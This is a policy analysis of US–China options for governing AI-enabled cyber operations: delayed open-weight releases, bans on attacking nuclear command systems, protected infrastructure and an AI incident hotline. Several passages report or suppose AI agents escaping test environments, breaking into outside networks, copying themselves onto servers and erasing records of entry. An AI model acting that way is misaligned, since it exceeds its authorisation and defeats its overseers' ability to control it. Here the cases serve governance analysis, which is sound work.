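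Intelligence agencies would lose out, since a flaw is no longer useful for spying once everyone has repaired it. American agencies already decide case by case whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their own products to its industry ministry within two days, and American analysts fear this gives Chinese spies an early look at them. AI may weaken the case for secrecy. If a rival's model is likely to find the same flaw within a few months, a country that keeps it secret has less time to use it for spying and leaves its own hospitals exposed.

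A government can see which flaws the other reports, but not the ones it keeps secret. It may also doubt the other's motive for reporting a flaw. Xiao recounts that China's national vulnerability database announced what it described as a backdoor in Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Americans could easily have taken this as an attack on a competitor.

Still, cheating would do less harm here than under the other arrangements. If one agency keeps ten flaws secret and reports a hundred, engineers can still repair the hundred, whereas a single published model can wipe out the benefit of everyone else's restraint.

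### What Washington and Beijing want

American policy now includes several of these measures, all voluntary for companies. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft had asked for up to 90 days, according to SiliconANGLE. The order also sets up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate to find flaws and distribute patches. It explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

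The threshold is secret. The Next Web reported in August that the tests used to assess hacking ability are also classified. According to Forlini (2026), the White House does not plan to publish the framework. Secrecy keeps companies from training models to score just below the threshold, but it also prevents China from adopting the American threshold or seeing whether American companies respect it.

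Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which instructs officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". It seeks a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries and offers companies help in protecting their models from theft and copying. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interprets the order and memorandum together as a turn towards caution. That is right about public release, but the memorandum pushes for faster adoption in the government's own use. The NSA, which sets the threshold for caution, is also one of the agencies that would most like to use the models for spying.

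China's intelligence services presumably want the same tools. Remler argues in *Red Lines* (2026) that Chinese companies could not refuse to supply them, because a 2017 law obliges every organisation to support state intelligence work. If so, the state could still obtain model weights that a Chinese company withheld from the public. The two governments could not reasonably hope to keep the strongest tools from each other, but they could hope to keep them from criminals, which was the aim Bessent described in May.

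The dispute over copying complicates even this limited aim. American officials and companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers to reproduce its abilities cheaply. Remler considers the practice part of a state strategy and says that models from at least seven Chinese developers threaten American security. After Kimi K3 appeared, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

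The dispute makes safety proposals look commercially motivated. Checking users would keep out hackers, but also Chinese engineers who collect a model's answers to train their own models. A threshold for releasing open weights would protect hospitals, but it would also remove the cheapest competition that American companies face. Beijing can point to American officials who state the commercial motive openly.

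China's public position is supportive but general. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for AI to be "secure and controllable" and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xiao conceded in early September that Beijing had not yet set out a clear agenda for the talks, and asked Washington not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of dialogue. The Commerce Department's move on chips three days before the Shenzhen summit was roughly what she had asked Washington to avoid.

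### A delay instead of a ban

China might accept a delay in publishing the most dangerous weights more readily than a ban. Moonshot already sells a model before publishing its weights. It put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in its own apps on 24 October and promised the weights by 4 November, 11 days later. A longer delay, perhaps three to six months for models that can complete whole attacks on defended networks, would let the company earn money from the model while others used it to find and repair flaws. Anyone could see whether the company had kept to the date. The delay would make Moonshot somewhat less appealing to developers who want to run the model themselves, and Chinese companies would want the same rule to apply to American open-weight models.

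In return, the United States could offer Chinese operators of critical infrastructure the patches from programmes like Glasswing, without giving them the models. This would put little burden on American companies and would address part of the complaint about exclusion. American intelligence agencies would probably object, since some of those patches would fix flaws they use to get into Chinese networks.

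The US government would also have to decide what it could promise about American companies. Participation is voluntary under the June order, so for now the United States would be asking China to enforce a limit that is only a recommendation for American companies.

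## Rules on what AI cyber operations may attack

Washington and Beijing are unlikely to give up AI hacking tools, but they could agree to leave certain targets alone, or to attack them only when a person has given the order. Such rules would do little about criminals, but they would be easier to write than limits on capability because nobody would have to measure what a model can do. The case for protection is strongest for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), since an intrusion there could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

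### How an intrusion could look like a first strike

Countries do not fully separate their nuclear and conventional systems. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also help defences aim at non-nuclear ones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), and the radars in China's air-defence system help protect both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, each side would have a good military reason to attack the other's systems. If China disabled a satellite to get its conventional missiles past American defences, the United States would also lose some of its ability to detect a nuclear attack. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) calls this danger "misinterpreted warning" in an abstract.

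Spying on such a system can cause the same alarm as attacking it. Acton (2020) explains in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that engineers may need longer to work out what a piece of malware does than leaders have to make a decision. Even if the engineers quickly establish that it can only copy files, the intruder could use the same access to install something destructive. Attackers also plant code in peacetime and leave it inactive until they need it, so finding code that does nothing is not reassuring either.

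Officials who find an intruder may well assume the worst and feel pressure to strike first. Thomas Carothers, then interim president of the Carnegie Endowment, gave this warning in his foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Levite, Lyu and colleagues, 2021), which American and Chinese experts wrote together over four years. He thought the danger was especially evident between the United States and China because, unlike the United States and Russia, they have never defined their relationship as one of mutual vulnerability, in which each accepts that the other could destroy it in retaliation.

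Acton describes three mistakes that could make a government believe its nuclear forces are under attack. The government could take spying for sabotage, malware could spread by accident from a conventional system to a nuclear one, or the government could blame its rival for a third party's actions. An autonomous AI agent could cause the first two at once. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, an American commander tells an agent to map the network behind China's coastal air defences. The agent finds a password that also opens a communications server, copies itself there and erases the record of its entry. It has no information that the server also carries messages to a nuclear missile brigade.

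Chinese engineers then find hidden code on a nuclear communications line and can't tell whether it is meant to monitor the line or disable it. Their leaders might move mobile launchers out of their bases to avoid losing them. American satellites would see the launchers move, and Washington might fear a Chinese attack, although the only order anyone had given was to map an air-defence network.

Acton thinks it fanciful that a cyber "kill switch" could permanently disable a country's nuclear command. Countries have backup systems, so a real attack would at most delay a launch. But a government can still fear such an attack. If it doubts that it could detect a skilled hacker, finding no sign of one won't reassure it much, and its own operators may prefer to blame hackers for a breakdown that was their own fault.

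Even in peacetime, this fear might lead a government to remove permissive action links, the electronic locks on nuclear weapons, in case hackers used them to block an authorised launch. It might also let more junior officers order a launch without hearing from the capital. Both steps would weaken the human control that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima, so protecting NC3 from hackers would support that promise.

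### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published proposals for such protection in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both are members of a long-running Track II dialogue. A Reuters report on AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes both proposals.

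Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Finally, he wants the two countries to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they cannot use the term to justify different amounts of autonomy.

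Sisson and Jiang agree about AI that attacks without orders, but differ about what a person may order it to attack. Sisson's rule concerns who decides, so it would permit an AI attack on a power grid if an officer approved it. Jiang's protections for energy, finance and healthcare seem to put some weight on the target, whoever gives the order. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, went further on nuclear command in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He suggested adding to the Lima statement a mutual pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all.

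| Operation | Sisson | Jiang | Kahl |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacks nuclear command on its own | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| A person orders an AI attack on nuclear command | Allowed | Not clearly banned | Banned |
| A person orders an AI attack on a power grid | Allowed | Some protection | Not covered |
| AI spies on nuclear command | Not covered | Not covered | Unclear |

Jiang comes closer to Kahl in a separate paper, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*. He proposes that the two countries explore commitments not to attack AI systems within each other's NC3, including by data poisoning (corrupting the data an AI system learns from). This would rule out any attack on those AI systems, even one that a person ordered or that used no AI. It would still allow an attack made without AI on a part of NC3 that has no AI in it, such as an older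 radio link.

For nuclear command, a ban on attacks is better than a rule about who authorises them. If Chinese engineers found malware on a missile brigade's network, learning that an American general had approved it would not reassure them. It might alarm them more, because it would rule out a mistake.

#### What each side would give up

The United States would probably find a full ban harder to accept than China would. Jiang notes that it has for years pursued a "left-of-launch" strategy of disabling enemy missiles before launch, partly through cyber operations against their command systems. The strategy has obvious appeal against North Korea. A pledge to China could still allow such operations against North Korea, but Beijing would know that the tools existed and might also work on Chinese missiles.

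Both countries also want to spy on each other's nuclear forces, for decent reasons. Acton points out that a satellite in low orbit cannot watch one place continuously, while an intruder in the right network perhaps could. Such spying can reassure a government that its rival is not preparing an attack, which makes everyone safer, but it can also reveal where the mobile launchers are, making them easier to destroy. A ban on all spying would therefore require both intelligence services to give up a lot, and it might remove some reassurance. Acton thinks unilateral restraint in risky operations and shared norms of behaviour are feasible in the short term.

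A more modest rule would forbid only autonomous agents from entering nuclear command networks, even to spy. Human teams could continue their current operations, with officers weighing each intrusion. States would lose little intelligence, and the rule would address the risk of an agent straying into these networks from another system.

#### Which systems count

A ban on attacking NC3 needs a definition of NC3, which is hard to write because, as Shanahan pointed out, nuclear command also depends on many ordinary networks. Neither government would give the other a list of its nuclear networks, since the list would identify targets. But without one, an attacker might not realise that a server supports nuclear forces.

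Jiang wants the two sides to explore how to distinguish, and avoid attacking, shared systems whose loss could be misunderstood. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, another contributor to Sisson's paper, doubts that this can go far because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional missions. He would put more effort into working out an opponent's intent during a crisis. He also calls a complete ban on AI inside NC3 unrealistic and recommends looking for red lines that both sides can accept (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*).

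The governments could still name broad categories, such as early-warning satellites, the links that carry launch orders and the command posts at either end, without revealing where anything is. These systems are already publicly known. Naming only broad categories would leave many shared systems unprotected, but an attacker could no longer plausibly claim to have attacked an early-warning satellite by mistake.

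Kahl also sees a problem with any pledge that depends on whether AI was used, because outsiders struggle to tell which military systems use it. A victim often could not show that AI had carried out an intrusion, so a ban on attacking NC3 by any means would be easier to judge than Kahl's own version.

#### What it takes to authorise an attack

Sisson's rule is more useful outside nuclear command, where governments will not give up attacks altogether. Its value depends on what the officer approves. An order to "disable the port's computers by Friday" lets the AI agent decide how to reach the computers, which ones to attack and how much damage to do. Sun warns that in many systems the human role has shrunk to formal approval, with little chance to intervene.

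An officer could not check every step at scale. If 500 agents each needed a decision every ten minutes, one officer would face 50 decisions a minute, or about one every 1.2 seconds. It would make more sense for the officer to approve the named network, the intended effect and an end time, and for the agent to stop and ask before it leaves that network. American forces are still working on this. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank told an audience in October that Army Cyber Command is constantly refining human oversight of AI (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*).

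An authorisation rule would be as hard to verify as the Lima promise. It could even give an attacking government the excuse that its agent had acted alone. Each government would therefore also need to accept responsibility for whatever its agents do, authorised or not.

Neither government has endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the two governments' September agreement does not restrain AI development and has no enforcement or verification. Earlier talks about hacking and nuclear weapons ran into trouble before they reached any wording. Levite and colleagues report that the United States wanted China to acknowledge that it had offensive cyber capabilities, while China wanted the United States to acknowledge that its own were superior and could threaten China's ability to retaliate.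 With a simple pledge, a country can promise not to attack something without admitting that it could.

### Civilian infrastructure

Written rules already cover cyber operations against power stations and hospitals. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. Under one norm, states should not conduct or knowingly support an operation that breaks international law and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or otherwise stops it from serving the public. Under others, states should not attack each other's computer emergency response teams or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful attacks. Later that year, the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the norms.

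The infrastructure norm has several gaps. It covers only operations that already break international law, and states disagree about which ones do. An attacker can claim that damage was unintentional. Each country decides what counts as its own critical infrastructure. Most important, the norm covers damage, but many of the accusations governments now make against each other are about preparing to cause damage later.

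#### Volt Typhoon

In 2023 Microsoft gave the name Volt Typhoon to a group of hackers it linked to the Chinese state. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The group mostly used tools already on the machines, which made it hard to spot. The agencies saw little value for spies in many of these networks and concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis or war.

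China denied this, and its national computer virus centre blamed a criminal ransomware gang and accused Washington of inventing the story. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions in private, at a meeting in Geneva the previous December. They had linked them to American support for Taiwan, which the Americans took as a warning.

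If the American account is right, Volt Typhoon violated the spirit of the 2015 norm, but China could argue that it complied with the letter because power and water services continued. The best rule for this case would forbid planting or keeping the means of disruption in certain civilian systems during peacetime, whether or not anyone used them.

China makes similar complaints. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the NSA had been attacking the National Time Service Center since 2022. The centre keeps China's official time, which banks, power grids and telephone networks rely on. Earlier that year, police in Harbin named three people they said were NSA agents and accused them of attacks on infrastructure in the surrounding province. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence on either side. American forces have shown an interest in this kind of access,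 though. In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that they had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning.

Jiang lists American doctrines that worry Chinese strategists. "Persistent engagement" means confronting hackers continuously, often outside American networks, and "hunt forward" means sending teams to look for intruders on allies' networks. Americans describe both as defensive. Chinese strategists fear that they could also support broader attacks on China, and an intruder's access would look much the same whether the purpose was defense or attack.

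#### Negative lists

Xiao suggests that the two governments identify protected categories of infrastructure and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable. The proposal is only a few words long and includes no list. But it has two advantages over the UN norm, because two governments can be more specific than nearly 200, and a list can name activities as well as targets.

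Agreeing on such rules through the UN would be slow. The UN's previous working group on cyber security finished in July 2025, and its permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026. It includes every member state and works by consensus, so any government can block a new norm. It could help explain the existing norms and spread them to countries with weaker defences, but it is a poor place for the United States and China to negotiate about code in each other's power stations.

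Hospitals and emergency services would be the easiest to include on a bilateral list of off-limits targets, because disrupting them brings little military benefit and a great deal of blame. A ban on changing bank and stock exchange records would probably come next, since China and the United States trade and invest so heavily with each other that false records in one country would hurt the other. Power, ports and telecommunications are harder because they serve military bases as well as homes, and an army planning for a war over Taiwan would want to be able to slow the other side's ships and aircraft. Volt Typhoon's known targets included Guam, a Pacific island with major American bases.

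Two governments could set different rules for peacetime and war. In peacetime, neither would install disruptive code in the other's civilian power, water or transport systems. In war, the laws of war would apply, which allow attacks on some facilities that support armed forces. But an attacker who waits until war starts may not get into these systems in time, so I don't expect either military to accept the peacetime rule for every port and power station. A short list of protected facilities that both might respect would be more useful than a long one that both are already breaking.

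### The 2015 agreement on commercial theft

The United States and China have made one real agreement about hacking targets. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and Obama agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime investigations, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

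The promise did not cover ordinary espionage. Earlier that year the United States had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the personnel records of about 21.5 million people from the federal government. Because that theft was meant to help spies, the agreement would have permitted it. American officials had always wanted to keep the distinction between espionage and commercial theft, since their own agencies spy on foreign governments and companies but say they do not pass secrets to American firms.

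The United States put pressure on China before the agreement. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that benefited from their thefts, and at the end of August *The Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese firms. Within two weeks Xi sent his domestic security chief, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington, and the two sides settled the main points before Xi arrived.

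#### Why the intrusions fell

FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known measurement in June 2016. It studied 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests, and found that the number of intrusions had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Weakness |
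|---|---|---|
| The agreement and the threat of sanctions | Meng's hurried visit; intrusions stayed low afterwards | The fall began too early |
| Public exposure and the 2014 charges | The timing fits | Hackers could have changed their methods instead of stopping |
| Xi's military reforms and campaign against corruption | They brought freelance hacking by soldiers under tighter control | They may have moved the work to other agencies |
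| Better concealment | Civilian intelligence and its contractors took over from clumsier military units | Nobody can count intrusions that nobody detects |

FireEye thought that several of these causes had worked together, and that the remaining hackers had become more focused. The 90% figure is especially hard to interpret because the hackers may also have become better at hiding. Suppose hackers carry out 100 intrusions and a company detects 60. Later they carry out 60, but more carefully, and the company detects only six. Detected intrusions have fallen by 90%, although actual intrusions have fallen by 40%.

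The agreement probably helped to keep the number down, but it did not cause the whole decline. Xi may have found it convenient to promise something he was already doing for his own reasons. Some theft also continued. CrowdStrike, another security company, said it had detected Chinese attempts to hack American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the announcement, starting the next day.

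#### The charge that China broke it

By 2018 American officials were saying openly that China had broken its promise. A senior NSA official said so in November, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign against dozens of technology companies. According to the charges, the men worked for a private company in Tianjin and acted with the city's state security bureau. Britain and other allies also blamed China, which called the accusations fabricated.

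To prove a breach, Washington had to show who had done the hacking, that the Chinese government had carried it out or knowingly supported it, and that the aim was to help companies. The aim is especially hard to prove in China, where a stolen jet engine design could go to a state-owned firm that supplies both airlines and the air force. The use of contractors made the government's role harder to prove. A year earlier, prosecutors had charged three men at a security company in Guangzhou without accusing the government of involvement, even though private researchers had already tied the company to Chinese intelligence.

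The threat of sanctions worked best while it was specific and had not been carried out, because Beijing could see which companies it might protect by agreeing. In 2018 the Trump administration cited cyber theft as one reason for new tariffs, but by then China faced American trade penalties over many other complaints, and stopping the theft alone would not have lifted them. A future agreement would be more likely to succeed if each side knew in advance which penalty would follow which breach, and could expect the penalty to end when the breach did.

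The 2015 wording arguably covers stealing an AI model's weights to help a Chinese or American company, since weights are trade secrets, but it would not cover stealing them for an intelligence agency. Sanctions would also do little to protect NC3, because an attack could do its damage within hours. Restraint there has to depend on each government's fear of what its own intrusion might trigger.

### What AI changes

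AI agents can already take over some well-defended test networks without help, and their speed is the most immediate concern for these rules. Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other side would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. An authorisation rule should therefore cover automatic counterattacks. It should let software block an intruder at home on its own, but require a person's approval before the software follows the intruder into a foreign network.

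The number of operations also affects the risk. Suppose each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of straying into a system connected to nuclear forces. With 100 operations a year, the chance of at least one such accident is about 10%. With 1,000 it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is more than 99%. These figures assume that the operations are independent, which they would not be in practice, since copies of one agent may share the same fault. Still, a risk per operation that a government could reasonably take with a few human teams may be unacceptable with thousands of agents.

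The risk of accidental damage makes this worse. Acton notes that attackers usually can't learn from testing what sophisticated malware will do, because they must tailor it to each target and it stops working once the target finds it and closes the way in. An agent that improvises its attack is even harder to test. In a military operation, an agent that behaved as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face could leave a permitted network and enter a forbidden one.

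Attribution may also become harder. Investigators often identify hackers by their tools and habits, and those clues are less useful when many groups run the same open-weight model. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that AI could also give states with little technology, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a nuclear power's systems. A third country could leave Washington suspecting Beijing, either by mistake or because it wanted to provoke a crisis. But AI may also help defenders examine malware faster, which could shorten the dangerous period in which they don't know what it does.

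Agents also create a new version of the problem with contractors. The phrase "knowingly support" let a government deny knowing what a private company was doing, and a government could now make the same claim about its own software. A new agreement should avoid that phrase for AI. It could instead require each government to keep its agents out of the other's nuclear command systems, build in a way to stop them, and remove any that get in by mistake. A government would be responsible for removing its agent even if the agent had exceeded its orders, though the other side might take that into account in its response.

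## Notifying a rival of AI accidents

An AI agent that enters a foreign network by mistake looks like an attack until someone explains the error. In September 2026, the United States and China announced an incident channel meant for such explanations. Apart from further talks, it is the only AI measure both governments confirmed in 2026, and it would not restrict what either government does.

The White House and China each described the channel in a single sentence. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert.

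The channel could be useful for all three dangers, although callers would have different things to explain and to hide:

| Domain | Possible event | What the caller could disclose | What the caller would want to hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Warning software gives a false alarm and crews go on alert | The alert came from a fault and is ending | How the software failed |
| Biology | Thieves copy a model that can help design pathogens | Which model, when, and whether copies are online | What the model does best |
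| Cyber | A defensive agent breaks into a foreign network | Where and when it got in, and how to remove it | The software flaw it used |

Mistakes in one domain can also spread to another. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks, possibly including cyber attacks.

### Which events count

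*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh, offers the most detailed design. The American think tank IAPS published it a few months before the announcement. An event would count as an incident if an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or falls into the wrong hands, and the danger to life or property calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Karson and Koh exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse, and leave hostile acts by either state to other channels.

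Xiao's list is longer and includes unexpected behaviour by advanced models and newly found flaws in AI systems. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts how OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' networks. A channel might cover events of this kind. The narrower definition might not cover an agent that copied a few files from one Chinese company, though Beijing would want to know about it.

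The exclusion of hostile acts is hard to apply because the victim of an intrusion must decide whether to retaliate without knowing, as the caller does, whether anyone ordered it. Each side should therefore be able to ask whether the other is responsible for an incident, as well as report its own accidents. A workable test for reporting an event might be whether the other government could mistake it for a deliberate act, or would need to act quickly to protect people.

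The channel would still miss some dangerous mistakes. Biddle describes a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model in the spring of 2026 to produce an intelligence report. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. They would have been very unlikely to warn Beijing in advance, and nobody could have reported the error until someone found it.

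### Who calls whom

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department handle notifications on the American side with help from CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, which already works with the main American developers. In China, the foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because China tends to cut military contacts when relations worsen.

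Jiang wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents instead, according to AsiaOne. A civilian official may not be able to reach a commander in time, as the scenario below shows. The best arrangement is probably a civilian desk with a direct line to military duty officers on its own side. The two countries could also mention AI in their planned memorandum on military crises, so that officers don't have to work out which channel applies.

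A notice can reach a rival government without reaching the people who need it. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but nobody told the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, possibly for the first time in an alert.

### Twenty-five minutes

Jiang's worry about automatic cyber defences shows how quickly the message would have to arrive. Suppose relations are already tense:

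| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Suspicious traffic reaches an American military supply network from a server in China that criminals have hijacked |
| 1 | Defensive AI blocks the traffic, follows it back and shuts down the server without asking anyone |
| 3 | The server also carried data from a coastal radar, and Chinese operators lose the radar picture |
| 7 | Chinese engineers find American code and cannot tell whether an attack has begun |
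| 9 | American operators notice that their software has left its own network, and stop it |
| 12 | A Chinese commander asks for permission to disable the American supply network |
| 25 | Permission arrives |

In one version, the American duty officer may send a standard message without asking anyone. It takes three minutes to fill in. The officer gives the server's address and the time of entry, states that nobody ordered the intrusion and that the software has stopped, and promises another message within half an hour. The message leaves at minute 12. The Chinese contact confirms receipt, has it translated and passes it to the commander by minute 20. The engineers check the address and time against their own records. The commander keeps the defences up but withdraws the request.

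In the other version, officials in Washington have to approve the message, which takes 30 minutes, so it leaves at minute 39 and reaches the commander at minute 47. By then China has disabled the supply network, so American commanders face a deliberate attack, and the explanation sounds like an excuse. The message could still prevent a second round of attacks, but China would have to admit that it had retaliated against an accident.

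Deciding the wording in advance saves 27 minutes here, far more than a faster connection could. The existing military line would be no use because, according to Karson and Koh, setting up a call takes 48 hours' notice. The eight minutes on the Chinese side are my most optimistic assumption, given how earlier calls have gone.

### The Moscow hotline and the rules at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 because ordinary diplomacy had been too slow during the Cuban missile crisis. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, writes that the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph, and its ambassador could only hope that the messenger would not stop on the way.

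The first hotline carried text, which gave each side time to read and think. It proved useful during the Six-Day War of 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. The line also carried a threat two days later, when the Soviet premier warned of military action unless Israel stopped fighting.

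Two later agreements dealt with accidents more directly. In 1971 the two countries promised to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents and of some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests an AI version that would also cover large training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Those additions would be much harder to agree on than accident reports, because they would reveal each side's progress.

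The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for how American and Soviet crews should behave when they met. Ships had to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and refrain from aiming weapons in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year to review complaints. American officials reported far fewer dangerous encounters than in the 1960s, and the agreement stayed in force through the tensions of the early 1980s. But it didn't prevent deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

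The yearly meetings may be the most useful part to copy. AI specialists who regularly discussed minor accidents would find it easier to understand each other during a serious one. A similar agreement has support on both sides. An American commission on AI has proposed one for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model.

Nobody can say confidently how many crises these arrangements prevented. Ruhl points out that most of the messages are secret and that we cannot rerun history without the hotline. *Call me maybe*, an investigation for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence that hotlines work. The case for them rests on a few good examples and a plausible explanation.

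### Calls that China did not take

The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence officials since 2008. They added video to the defence line in 2015 and set up a separate hotline for cybercrime in 2016. The record of crisis contacts between them, on these lines and by other means, is poor. Most of the cases below come from Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*:

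| Year | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin, China's leader, refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American intelligence aircraft and a Chinese fighter collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | Chinese officers fear an American attack before the presidential election | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart and reassures him |
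| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visits Taiwan | The American defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory | China's defence minister refuses the defence secretary's call |

In the balloon case, China said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. The Americans had thought the defence line was meant for exactly this kind of incident.

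McFarland and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University give several reasons for the silence. Information in the Chinese system mostly flows downward, and few officials below the top can make decisions in a crisis. A junior officer who spoke directly to the Americans could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to answer until the leadership has consulted the relevant agencies and chosen a position, which can take days.

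Chinese leaders also see American patrols near China as the real problem, and suspect that a hotline makes the patrols look acceptable and encourages the Americans to take more risks. Freeman and McFarland sum up this view of hotlines as "seatbelts for speeders". Some Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain a stronger negotiating position, and quick reassurance would waste that chance.

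The 2020 call went better, they suggest, because China thought military action might be imminent and wanted to know what the Americans intended. An AI accident could produce the same fear, which is some reason for optimism. But the Belgrade bombing is the closest precedent, because the Americans had done real damage and wanted to explain that it was unintended. Jiang would not take the call, and many Chinese people never believed the explanation.

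A text channel would make the Chinese hierarchy less of an obstacle. Freeman and McFarland adopt Ruhl's suggestion that the recipient should be able to acknowledge a message without formally replying. A Chinese duty officer could then confirm receipt without negotiating or speaking for China. In the scenario, the commander needs only the American message. The leadership would still have to allow the duty officer to pass the message on at once.

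### Whether to believe the caller

A government could call a deliberate attack an accident to delay its rival's response. Leaders have lied over a hotline before. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, President Carter protested over the hotline to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, who replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops. Carter said publicly that this was obviously false, since the Afghan president had been killed in the takeover.

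Even an unreliable message can be informative if liars send it less often than honest callers do. Suppose the Chinese commander thinks there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. The Americans would send an explanation promptly after 80% of accidents, and would send a false one after 20% of deliberate attacks. When a message arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 20%

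If the message includes something that only 5% of attackers would give away, the chance falls to about 6%. The best candidate is a copy of the intruding code with instructions for removing it, because the Chinese engineers could check both and an attacker who handed them over would lose the tool. An honest caller would lose it too, and American cyber commanders may not want to reveal a valuable tool to explain one accident, so the governments should decide beforehand when they would reveal one.

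The channel also creates a danger, because if the Americans usually explain their accidents, silence suggests a deliberate attack. With the figures above, the probability of a deliberate attack rises to 80% if no message comes, although the American operators may not have noticed the accident yet. The channel therefore needs a standard reply for a government that doesn't know the answer to a question it has received. Jiang's proposal would let a caller say that an operation was still under investigation, which is less reassuring than a denial but easier to say truthfully.

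### An excuse for carelessness

The Chinese complaint about speeders could apply to AI as well. If a quick message settled every incident, a government might restrict its AI agents less, and a company might test dangerous models less carefully. A notification should therefore not excuse the sender. It could set a deadline for a second message that explains the cause and what the sender has changed. If a government reported the same fault three times, its own reports would then be evidence of negligence.

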